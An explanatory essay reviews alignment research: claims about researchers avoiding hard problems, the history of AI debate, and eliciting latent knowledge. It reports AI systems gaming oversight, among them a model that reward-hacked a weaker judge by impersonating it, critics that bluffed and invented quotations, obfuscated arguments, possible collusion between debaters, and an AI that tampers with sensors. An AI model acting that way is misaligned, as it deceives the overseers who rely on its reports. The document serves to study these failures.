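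Researchers who work directly on hard problems get little feedback. Another commenter quoted the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy, who said that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning "without regular contact with reality". An easy problem can be worth choosing because an experiment will show when the researcher is wrong. Several people in the discussion wanted alignment to have researchers like Darwin and Einstein, who went for years without publishable results on their main question, but it is hard to see how a funder could tell such researchers from those who will never get anywhere.

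The value of working on a problem also depends on how neglected it is. A discussion in 2026 drew on an argument by the researcher Wei Dai, who divides safety problems into legible ones, which companies and governments can easily understand, and illegible ones, which they can't. Companies already have a motive to solve a legible problem that stops them selling a product, so a researcher who solves it early may add very little, however tractable and important it is. One reply was that a company might fix a problem well enough to sell the product but not well enough to make it safe. That seems right, but the researcher would still contribute less than the size of the problem suggests.

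### Do researchers really flinch?

One sceptic asked whether anyone behaves like Carol, given that people in AI safety win respect for pointing out new difficulties such as sensor tampering. Another person replied that people certainly do, and said that five years earlier researchers had admitted almost openly that the real problems were too hard, that they needed to eat and have friends, and that they would look for funding for something vaguely related. Both accounts could be true, because a researcher can win respect for naming a difficulty and then work on something else.

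The rest of the evidence is anecdotal and mixed. A commenter who had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety over two years said that the vast majority worked on what was tractable or comfortable. The sceptic estimated that about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew did work that looked good for the central problem, and doubted that Wentworth could persuade those people otherwise. These impressions come from different social circles, and nobody in the discussion had a representative sample. Both also depend on the speaker's view of which work is useful.

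Researchers may also have left hard theoretical problems because MIRI, which pioneered that kind of work, admitted defeat. According to another commenter, many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. They may have overreacted to one organisation's failure, but they were responding to evidence rather than flinching from difficulty.

Wentworth thinks researchers avoid the hard problems because of how the field recruits. Wentworth says most newcomers are typical science and engineering undergraduates who arrive through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. But in Wentworth's view, it takes roughly the skills of a physics postdoc to see how to start on the core problems. The proposed remedy is to recruit physicists and give them a community mostly separate from the existing one.

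Several people disputed this. One reviewer said that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of researchers at MATS, a large training programme for the field. Another called the remedy, in effect recruiting cleverer people, neither interesting nor insightful. Wentworth explained in the comments that his point was mainly about the applied mathematics that physicists know, since people often start on a hard problem by borrowing a tool from a similar one. A more favourable reviewer thought the passages on recruitment and flinching were perceptive, but doubted that good research has to start from the central problem, since some of it comes from people with well-developed taste who follow their curiosity.

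### Ngo's account: incentives and loose arguments

In Wentworth's account, researchers work on the wrong problems mainly because the right ones are difficult. In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo puts more weight on money, prestige and closeness to power. Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, and the post is partly a confession. He argues that alignment researchers did a great deal to speed up AI capabilities, although their stated plan had been to advance alignment faster than capabilities.

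By this account, researchers came to justify projects by their expected consequences, and such arguments are very easy to skew. The future could go in so many ways that almost any project helps in some of them. Someone who already wants to do a project, or whose employer wants it, can focus on those scenarios. Colleagues rarely objected, because they were reluctant to accuse anyone, especially someone powerful, of motivated reasoning.

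Ngo's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its outputs. Around 2018, researchers had three leading proposals for scalable oversight, including debate. They then spent much of their time on RLHF, as a first step towards something more ambitious. Ngo says that they mostly never took the next step, and that a far-sighted person who only wanted more capable AI would have done much the same work.

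Other examples follow the same pattern. Some alignment researchers joined OpenAI's WebGPT project, which let a model browse the internet, after hearing that a model that could look things up would be more honest. According to Ngo, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code. Anthropic's first paper described the company's general-purpose assistant as a laboratory for alignment, but the company had to build the assistant before it could study how to make it helpful, honest and harmless.

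Ngo is especially critical of arguments about an "overhang", a stock of easy improvements that developers could make all at once. According to these arguments, using up the improvements now would make later progress slower and less dangerous. Ngo objects that people used this reasoning to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness of AI, each time assuming that something else would hold progress back. A commenter replied that Ngo misreads the argument. In the commenter's view, starting earlier would bring dangerous AI sooner, but with less computing power available, the last and most dangerous stage would go more slowly, when extra months are most valuable.

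Ease also plays some part. A commenter on an earlier post in the series thought that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, particularly when AI was weak. If so, researchers may not have had a better option, and it isn't clear that anyone made a mistake. A researcher on *Safetywashing*, a study of safety benchmarks, reported in the comments that about half of the benchmarks tested were highly correlated with general capabilities, which is some evidence that the two kinds of work overlap. But the overlap doesn't show why anyone chose the work, because Ngo's explanation and the one based on ease both predict it.

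The best evidence about motives is what Ngo says about himself. He says prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI, and that he once strongly downvoted a post about the community's reluctance to challenge the company because he was afraid of alienating it. He has to infer most other people's motives from what they did, and at least one inference was mistaken. In his post, he originally criticised Dario Amodei, who led the scaling-laws work at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, for being unwilling to hold back the paper on that work. Ngo withdrew the criticism after one reader pointed out that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months, and another said they had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it.

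### Objections to Ngo

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, replied to Ngo that starting with RLHF, the more tractable method, was good scientific practice. He argued that debate also uses human judgements, so without RLHF as a baseline, researchers who got debate to work couldn't have told whether the debating helped or whether the human judgements alone would have done as well. Marks also thinks that practical results help to expose illusory insights, and that Ngo is too confident about recognising real progress without such results.

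Ngo replied that asking whether a method works yields very little information, and that researchers could learn far more from debate by trying to understand it. This doesn't really answer the point about baselines, because understanding what debating adds still requires comparing it with a baseline.

Marks also asked for a proper account of the benefits. Today's AI systems could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, and they write out their reasoning in text that people can monitor. Alignment work may deserve some of the credit. Ngo thought that most of this was luck, and that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise. But if so, nobody can show that the work did more harm than good either. Ngo accepted this, and said he wasn't confident that accelerating AI was bad for the world. He claimed that people who achieve the opposite of what they set out to do, and don't hold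 each other to account for it, shouldn't be trusted with great power.

Another commenter, Lukas, didn't think Ngo could avoid the calculation. The researchers had never said that speeding up AI was harmless, only that other benefits could outweigh the harm. A critic has to compare the two to show that they reasoned badly by their own standards. Ngo could instead show that the arguments were so one-sided, or changed so conveniently, that rationalisation explains them better. For example, Christiano's retrospective on RLHF didn't originally mention ChatGPT.

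A commenter recalled that Yudkowsky, one of the field's harshest critics, had praised an early OpenAI paper that used human feedback to train a model to summarise text. Yudkowsky liked it because the researchers had realised that their method would break down under too much optimisation and had measured when it did. Ngo called this surprising, and said it moved him somewhat towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight. Praise from a hostile critic at the time is better evidence here than anyone's later reconstruction, although Yudkowsky was praising the measurement and not the whole programme.

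Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, largely agreed about the incentives but doubted that appeals to integrity could overcome them. In early 2023 the group discussed how to make language models better at working through problems and acting as agents. It saw that these ideas would advance capabilities and didn't write them up. It got almost no credit for this, and for the next few years it struggled to keep staff and raise money, though its funding has since grown. Its case is much like Alice's, except that the group had no results to show because it chose not to publish them, and funders who reward visible output will drop researchers in either position.

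Ngo's explanation also doesn't easily account for people who left leading companies. Christiano and Jacob Hilton, who worked on WebGPT, both left OpenAI for a small organisation devoted to alignment theory, which is surprising if prestige motivated them. Ngo replied that a few years at a leading company bring most of the benefits, so people who leave afterwards don't contradict the theory. But the theory then fits both those who stay and those who leave, so careers alone are weak evidence for or against it.

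### What would tell streetlighting from sensible prioritisation?

Both explanations predict that researchers will crowd into easy problems, so counting staff or papers can't distinguish them. The explanations differ on how researchers will respond when they learn that their problem is as easy as ever but that solving it does little to relieve the bottleneck. Researchers who chose the problem because ease and importance together made it the best option should then leave or change their approach, while those who chose it only for its ease will stay as long as the results keep coming.

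To observe streetlighting, we need to know how the researchers originally expected their results to carry over to the hard problem, preferably from something they wrote at the time. We also need a way to test whether the results do carry over. For debate, there is a fairly natural test. Debates are easy to run on questions the judge could have answered unaided, but researchers want to use debate on questions the judge couldn't. An experimenter can approximate these by hiding information from the judge, and then see whether debate still beats a simpler baseline. If debate repeatedly failed this test and the researchers went on publishing results from the easy version, that would be good evidence of streetlighting. If they turned to the cases where debate failed, that would be evidence against it, even if they never solved them.

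The optimizer's curse should produce a different track record from streetlighting. A team that chose its agenda based on an overly optimistic estimate will miss its milestones, while a team that chose a problem because it was easy may meet every milestone without getting closer to solving the bottleneck.

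## What obstacles did AI debate meet, and how far have they been removed?

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced debate in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. They explained how it would work, why they were hopeful and what might go wrong, so we can compare their expectations with what happened.

### The 2018 proposal

Two AI debaters each answer a question. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each learns in training to find flaws in what the other says. After training, people can use the system's first answer without running a debate.

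Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice says the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never has to compare everything about the two places. If both debaters choose their best arguments, one short exchange is evidence about all the exchanges they could have had, much as one game between Go professionals helps an amateur tell which player is better.

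The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether this holds in a given setting. If it did, they hoped training would settle into a state where both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they could.

"AI safety via debate" listed its reasons for optimism as "Agents can admit ignorance", "No one is forced to lie" and "Debate is self play". A debater can say that a question is too hard, and win by defending that claim. Debaters also choose what to argue for, and may even give the same answer, so the rules don't reward defending an assigned falsehood. Self-play, in which a system improves by competing against itself, had already produced superhuman Go programs.

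Self-play was a reason to consider debate tractable, since it was a powerful training method that already existed. But Irving and colleagues also compared debate with amplification, a related method in which a person breaks a question into subquestions for the AI to answer. They had come across debate while trying to understand amplification better, and they claimed it was more powerful because it might still work when finding the right subquestions is beyond human ability. They didn't present debate as the easy choice, though Wentworth later treated it as one.

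An analogy with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, shows how much they hoped for. Suppose the judge is an efficient algorithm $H$, meaning that its running time grows only as a power of the length of the question. On its own, $H$ can solve the problems in the class called P. If an AI proposes an answer and $H$ only has to check it, they can solve the problems in NP, which most researchers believe is larger. If a second AI can object to the answer, the range grows again. With many rounds, Alice can win the debate about a question $q$ when

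$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

This means that Alice has an opening statement $x_0$ after which she can answer every reply Bob might make, at each turn, until $H$ agrees. Such debates can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

For example, suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a billion. She must also say how many lie in each half of that range. If the total is wrong, the figure for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice splits it again, and after about 30 rounds only one number is left, which the judge can check is prime or not. The judge has done some additions and tested one number instead of a billion.

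Bob can do this only if he knows which half is wrong. The theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and didn't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

"AI safety via debate" reported one formal experiment, which used pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the picture, while the judge saw only the pixels that they chose to reveal. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. A judge that saw six random pixels named the right digit 59.4% of the time, and debate raised this to 88.9%. With four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. These results depended on making the program that argued for a false digit commit to that digit in advance. Without that rule, the program arguing for the true digit won only 74.4% of the six-pixel games and 59.7% of the four-pixel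 games.

The lying debater could pick misleading pixels but couldn't fake one, so honesty had a much larger advantage in the game than in ordinary argument. Irving and colleagues said that debate in natural language was still only a proposal. They worried that judges might believe whatever they wanted to hear or fail to follow the argument, and admitted that training superhuman AI to be convincing "sounds dangerous".

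### The fault that nobody could repair

By 2020, Barnes and Christiano had tested debate with people as debaters and judges, using physics problems that were hard for the judges (*Debate update*). The judges they first recruited online were often inattentive or reasoned poorly, so they began accepting only people who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly. Judges also had to get at least one easy physics problem wrong. Dishonest debaters still found many ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them.

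| Dishonest tactic | Repair |
|---|---|
| Dodging questions and steering away from weak points | Both sides state explicit claims, and one disputed claim becomes the topic of the next round |
| Making true claims that mislead when taken together | The opponent can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Using an ambiguous word and choosing its meaning later | The opponent can question a saved copy of the debater, which doesn't know how the debate went on |
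| Returning to the same point forever | Choosing the next topic costs part of the score |
| Claiming 99.99% certainty when 98% is right | Debaters are scored on how accurate their probabilities are, instead of on whether they win |

They had no repair for obfuscated arguments, which both debaters know to contain an error that neither can feasibly locate.

A dishonest debater could argue that 8,633 is prime by making 91 claims: that 2 doesn't divide it, that 3 doesn't divide it, and so on up to 92. (Larger numbers needn't be checked because the square root of 8,633 is just under 93.) Only the claim about 89 is false, because 89 × 97 = 8,633. An honest debater who has only run a standard test, which can show that a number isn't prime without revealing what divides it, knows that the argument contains an error but not where it is. A judge who checks ten of the claims at random has an 11% chance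 of finding it.

Anyone can check 91 claims, but Barnes and Christiano used RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody could check the whole list. The honest debater also has a long argument, the proof that the test is reliable, and the dishonest debater can say that this proof must contain a mistake somewhere. If the judge samples a few steps from either argument, those steps will almost certainly all be correct.

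Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate, since the honest debater could explain why the proof is so much easier to check than the list. They were more worried by the physics problems, where they could build dishonest arguments that looked just like honest ones. They also had a general recipe, in which the dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if their answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if their answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim is true and that it implies their answer, then defends both points in the same way. In formal logic, two rounds of this produce four claims, exactly one of which is false, and ten rounds produce 1,024 claims.

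Honest arguments could be just as fragile. In one partly written-out argument, the two debaters' probabilities for any of the final small questions were never further apart than about 100% and 96%. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

The two researchers concluded that their earlier hope had been "overly optimistic". If debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only a much smaller class of conclusions, called MA, which are roughly those whose whole supporting argument the debaters could write out. An expert may be rightly confident for reasons that don't fit into such an argument, such as years of experience with which approach works.

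The study was small, and Barnes and Christiano hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. But a dishonest debater needs only one strategy that works, and people had found one without any of the training an AI debater would get.

### Repairs in theory

The next theoretical advance, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, dropped the assumption of unlimited computing power. In its protocol, one debater writes out an entire computation, the other points to a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. The opponent has enough computing power to check every step, so it can find any error. The honest debater does little more work than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of human judgements stays the same however long the computation is.

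The drawback is that someone has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge. A follow-up post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, explains that this may be impossible for the problems that matter, because a model may have learned shortcuts that people can't judge. If it solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each unpacks into 1,000 steps that a person could check, the full argument has a million steps. Writing out only the first 1,000 and unpacking one that the opponent chooses would reduce the total to 2,000, but the opponent would have to know which of the 1,000 is wrong, so obfuscated arguments would be possible again.

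Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, lets Bob challenge a flawed argument without finding its error. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice splits a claim into subclaims, and Bob only estimates the probability that each is true. Alice must then pick one of Bob's estimates and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If Alice's argument contains an error that neither of them can find, Bob can give low probabilities to many subclaims, and Alice can't reliably show that any of these estimates is unreasonable. An honest Bob therefore wins on average against a dishonest Alice while using comparable computing power.

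Bob can use the same method against an honest but delicate argument. If a conclusion depends on 100 independent steps all being true and Bob rates each at 99%, the conclusion has only a 37% chance. Alice therefore needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in these probabilities. Without one, the protocol rejects her argument to be safe, even if it is correct. The original main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three of the current co-authors found and fixed the error.

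Barnes admired the mathematics but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In 2020, the difficulty was distinguishing obfuscated arguments from honest ones that are long and fragile, and this protocol rejects both.

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026), Li, Xun and colleagues worked out how much sensitivity hampers debate. In their example, a claim counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them, or 66, do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers are correct and support it, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 1/4 chance of catching a lie.

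If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one wrongly counted paper would overturn the majority, so Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol therefore lets Bob object that the argument is too sensitive, in which case Alice loses.

The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity, or $\rho$. To calculate it, Bob gives each subclaim $i$ a weight $t_i \geq 0$ and makes the total weight as small as possible:

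$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \geq 1 \ \text{ for every } B$$

Here $B$ stands for any set of subclaims whose answers, if all of them were wrong, would reverse the conclusion. Bob picks subclaim $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$. If Alice's conclusion is false, the subclaims she got wrong form one of these sets, so their weights add up to at least 1. Bob's chance of picking one of them is therefore at least $1/\rho$. With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, which makes $\rho$ about 4. With 50 supporting papers, $\rho$ is 50, and for a proof in which every step must hold, $\rho$ is the number of steps.

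The debate may have to go deeper, because whether a paper is correct depends on further evidence. After $d$ levels, Bob has followed the lie through every level with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$, so the debate has to be run about $\rho^d$ times. With 99 subclaims at every level, $\rho = 4$ and three levels, a single debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/64, and 300 debates catch it with 99% probability. Checking everything would take 970,299 judgements. But at ten levels $\rho^d$ is about a million, so even robust arguments require many debates when they are deep.

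Li and colleagues also proved that this number of questions is close to the lowest possible. If a protocol can only use human judgement by asking questions and getting answers, it can't reliably find the error with far fewer than $\rho^d$ questions, because some set of errors that reverses the conclusion would probably escape it. So cleverer rules of the same kind can't solve the problem of long, fragile arguments. In other areas of complexity theory, researchers got past such limits by using the inner workings of whatever answers the questions. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do this with human judgement, since it would be like reading its code. They leave open whether some weaker assumption about human judgement would help, or whether Bob could exploit the limits on Alice's computing power.

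### Experiments with hidden information

Researchers who wanted to test debate on language models had no AI that was far more capable than people, so most followed a 2018 suggestion to give the debaters information that the judge lacked. They often used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The debaters could read and quote the text, but the judge saw only the parts they quoted.

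Short debates on these questions didn't help judges in 2022. In 2023, Michael and colleagues used skilled human debaters and longer exchanges, and judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% for consultancy, a baseline in which a single expert argues for one answer, right or wrong. In 2024, Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters. With debate, weaker model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help.

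These gains were large, but they didn't carry over well to judges who could see everything. In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic, with debaters that were stronger than the judge but had no text hidden from it. Debate didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that some of the earlier benefit probably came from passing useful quotations to the judge rather than from helping the judge check an argument.

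Elasky and colleagues looked for the conditions under which debate helps a judge that sees the whole problem. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge's score gave equal weight to how well it handled correct and incorrect solutions. In three of five pairings of models, debate improved this score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. Debate made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later version that added mathematics, found that the judge also had to be above a certain level of ability.

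Rebuttals added no measurable benefit, and almost all the benefit came from one independent critique. This fits poorly with the theory, in which debate becomes powerful through many rounds. An answer followed by a single critique is useful, but it resembles ordinary peer review much more than the search through a huge argument that the founders had in mind.

### Training models to debate

The 2018 proposal was to train models to debate, but most of these experiments used models that hadn't been trained to do so. An early attempt at this training, in 2023, did not make judges significantly more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael succeeded in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), again on questions about a text hidden from the judge.

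The strongest result so far comes from Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which studied training a stronger model with rewards from a weaker one, the judge. In this setup, the stronger model often learns reward hacking, or exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task. The stronger model, called Alice, solved competition-style mathematics problems. The judge saw either Alice's solution alone or the solution with a critique from Bob, the same model in a different role. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

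Without Bob, Alice soon learned to hack the judge. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of Alice's solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or Bob. The judge gave increasing rewards while Alice's real accuracy fell. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The peak without Bob was 72.6%, and training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain was only about two percentage points, but Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the fact that accuracy didn't collapse, since on tasks without known answers nobody could tell when to stop training.

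Bob's results were less encouraging. In early runs, Bob learned to overwhelm the judge with long critiques and won almost every debate. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they think debate training teaches players to hack the judge by default unless they are restricted. Such a limit may also stop Bob from explaining a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob bluffed and invented quotations. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable, although an extra round did not help in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in 2026, the critic also learned to win with spurious objections, even though the solutions improved.

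In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models with the prover-estimator protocol. They reported misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions. The proof covers behavior at equilibrium, which real training may never reach.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

The largest recent test with people gave a positive result, though how positive depends on the standard we apply. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements. Human judges picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6%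 afterwards, while consultancy brought no improvement. When several people's verdicts were combined by a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. Developers would need model judges for most training because people are too slow and expensive to judge every debate.

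The 16-point improvement is statistically significant, and about half of the judges started with a mistaken belief, but random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Barnes had already objected to this kind of evidence in 2025, arguing that researchers should ask whether well-trained judges who engage deeply get the right answer with very high reliability, rather than whether debate beats a baseline by a significant margin. Experiments designed to show a margin need many cases, so each case has to be cheap to run and shallow. Irving agreed that the experiments since 2020 had mostly been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments.

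Barnes's standard seems right for debate's intended purpose. A method that catches somewhat more errors than its rival is useful in ordinary training, but that isn't enough for supervising a system that will search for the errors the judge misses.

### From winning debates to being safe

Even a very reliable judge would be only one part of an argument that a system is safe. In 2025, Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving sketched what the whole argument might look like for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. It needs four things to be true:

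- Training has made the AI good at debate.
- An AI that is good at debate is mostly honest.
- The AI doesn't become much less honest once people are using it.
- The company uses it only where occasional errors are tolerable.

These claims also assume that obfuscated arguments don't defeat the protocol and that training comes close to the equilibrium the theorems describe. The AI must also explore enough different behaviour in training, because the judge can't correct something the AI never tries. Elasky and colleagues say that their experiments test only a narrow prerequisite, whether debate gives the judge a more accurate signal on tasks with checkable answers. In their summary of the DeepMind work, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that two already misaligned AI systems could collude to fool the judge. Debate training therefore has to start before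 a model becomes misaligned.

Honesty may not be enough either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater who correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe. From the sound evidence for this, the debater picks the pieces that also hint at neglected maintenance, which the judge was never asked to consider. The judge reaches the right verdict, but the debater has also influenced what the judge believes about the maintenance.

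Holland and colleagues proved that this can happen in doubly-efficient debate. A debater who has to report a probability in each round can shift every report slightly in a chosen direction. Small enough shifts barely affect the chance of winning, but the information they carry accumulates over many rounds. As a partial remedy, the opponent can also challenge a steady drift across a series of reports. Checking a longer series reveals smaller shifts but takes the judge more work, and the remedy covers only this way of influencing the judge. The result is theoretical, and nobody has shown that a trained model does this.

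### Debate's promise in 2018, 2020 and 2026

Debate was proposed in 2018 as a way to get honest answers to questions far beyond the judge's abilities. The support for this was a theorem about debaters with unlimited computing power and a game played with the pixels of an image. Debate's promise fell sharply in 2020, when two of the people developing it, one of them a co-author of the original proposal, reported a general way for debaters to cheat. This was the most direct kind of revision, because the evidence was against the method itself.

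Debate has since recovered part of its promise, but for a narrower goal. In theory, it now protects against obfuscated arguments when a stable argument supports the truth, and Li and colleagues have shown why rules of this kind can't do much better. Kenton and colleagues call their training results a positive update on debate's feasibility. The founders hoped that both debaters would learn to be honest, whereas Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only Alice's first answer and accept that Bob may lie, as long as the pressure improves Alice's answer.

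The theoretical work on debate doesn't look much like streetlighting, since researchers spent years on the exact case in which debate had failed. The experiments are harder to defend, because most used short debates in which an obfuscated argument had little chance to appear. The value of the theoretical repairs depends on how many of the questions that matter for safety have stable arguments, which the experiments leave open.

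## What happened to the plan to elicit a model's latent knowledge?

Even a debate that works perfectly helps only with what an AI can explain to people with reasonable effort. A model may know more than that, and getting it to report what it knows is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) set out the problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano's small theory organisation.

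Their example is a vault with a diamond in it. An AI operates the vault's defences through sequences of actions too complicated for people to follow. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after each possible sequence. People judge whether the forecast video looks good, and the AI carries out a sequence that does. But the video would look just as good if the AI had swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera.

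More cameras would help for a while, but a more capable AI could fool those too. The predictor must be using information about the tampering, though, because it couldn't forecast the false picture otherwise. So Christiano and colleagues proposed adding a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Developers would train the reporter on cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it still answers honestly in cases that people can't judge.

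Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- The direct translator works out what the predictor's internal activity means in human terms, and reports that.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and reports that.

In the easy cases people believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers. They differ only when a plan would fool people, and nobody can label those cases correctly. Mistakes in the labels favor the human simulator, which reproduces them and so fits the data better than the honest reporter does.

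### Proposing solutions and breaking them

ARC treated the problem as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and the breaker describes a situation in which that training would produce a dishonest reporter. The situation doesn't have to be likely, because ARC wanted a method that works however the model thinks. If the builder can't show that the situation is implausible, the method fails and the builder tries another. Each round happens on paper, so researchers can reject many ideas in the time it would take to test one by experiment.

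The builder first tried to improve the training data. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the labels, since the operator knows about tricks that an observer would miss. But the reporter could learn to simulate an unusually thorough observer, who checks for every trick a person could think of. It would still not report a trick that relies on physics nobody knows.

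AI assistants, perhaps trained through debate, could instead teach people whatever the predictor knows, but this might cost far too much. Training a model to predict how proteins fold could be much cheaper than training one to explain why they fold that way. ARC wanted a solution that added only a little to the cost of training the AI, so it counted the approach as a failure even assuming that debate worked. If people did adopt the predictor's own picture of the world, they might not recognise anything in it as a diamond.

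Better data didn't separate the two reporters, so the builder tried penalising features that only the human simulator should have. One was complexity, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human thinking. But that model has a fixed size, while translating the predictor's knowledge gets harder as the predictor grows larger and stranger, so at some point the honest reporter becomes more complex than the human simulator. Penalising slow reporters seemed more promising, and ARC couldn't rule out that it would work with the right dataset. The builder also tried penalising answers that were inconsistent across many cases, but a dishonest reporter could learn to appear consistent.

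Other researchers tried to use consistency on real language models. According to EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, people most commonly find out what a model knows by asking it in some form. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues tried to avoid this by searching for a direction in a model's internal activity along which a statement and its negation get opposite values, as they would if the direction represented truth. Unlike a linear probe, this method needed no labelled examples, so it couldn't pick up human mistakes from the labels. But in 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that many properties other than truth pass the same test. In their experiments, the method often found whichever property was most prominent, such as the opinion of a character in the text. What a person would believe can also pass the test, so consistency alone isn't enough to distinguish the human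 simulator from the direct translator.

### Why ARC chose ELK

Christiano and colleagues said they worked on ELK mainly because it was important. They thought it contained much of the difficulty of alignment, because if people could get honest answers to simple questions about the future an AI was planning, they could reward it for keeping them safe instead of for making them look safe. They also wrote that many other lines of theoretical work didn't seem relevant to ELK. Christiano had come to the problem by looking for obstacles to methods such as debate, and had concluded that the most severe obstacles would remain even if those methods worked.

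They did mention tractability, writing that their approach "feels tractable and productive" because they had made rapid progress without getting stuck on philosophical questions about the nature of knowledge. ELK is also much narrower than alignment as a whole, and it let them set aside matters such as the complexity of human values. They hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either be much closer to solving ELK or clearly understand why it was so difficult.

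ELK was chosen because it was seen as part of the hard core of alignment, with tractability as a further requirement. MIRI had chosen its problems in much the same way. The 2021 report never favors ELK over another agenda for being easier. It does suggest that a method for the worst case might be easier to find than one that merely works in practice, since researchers can test ideas on very simple imaginary cases, but this is a reason to approach ELK in a certain way rather than a reason to choose it. Critics also saw ELK as hard, and in Wentworth's story it is the problem that Alice abandons. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) reports that ELK made sense as philosophy but was hard to turn into concrete experiments on current models.

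The report also invited readers to work on the problem, so we should discount its optimism a little. Christiano's estimates were more cautious than the text around them. He gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. If major progress required the problem to be solvable, a year without it should have lowered the chance that ELK is solvable from 50% to 33%, even if ARC did everything right.

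### Looking for the normal reason

In late 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) changed its approach. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a way to detect tampering in the vault example without training a reporter. Researchers start with cases where nobody has tampered with anything, and look for an explanation of why the model predicts that the diamond will appear on camera. The explanation might be that light bounces off a stable arrangement of atoms and into the lens. For each new case, they check whether that explanation still accounts for the model's prediction. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same, but the arrangement of atoms has changed, so the explanation no longer applies and the system raises an alarm.

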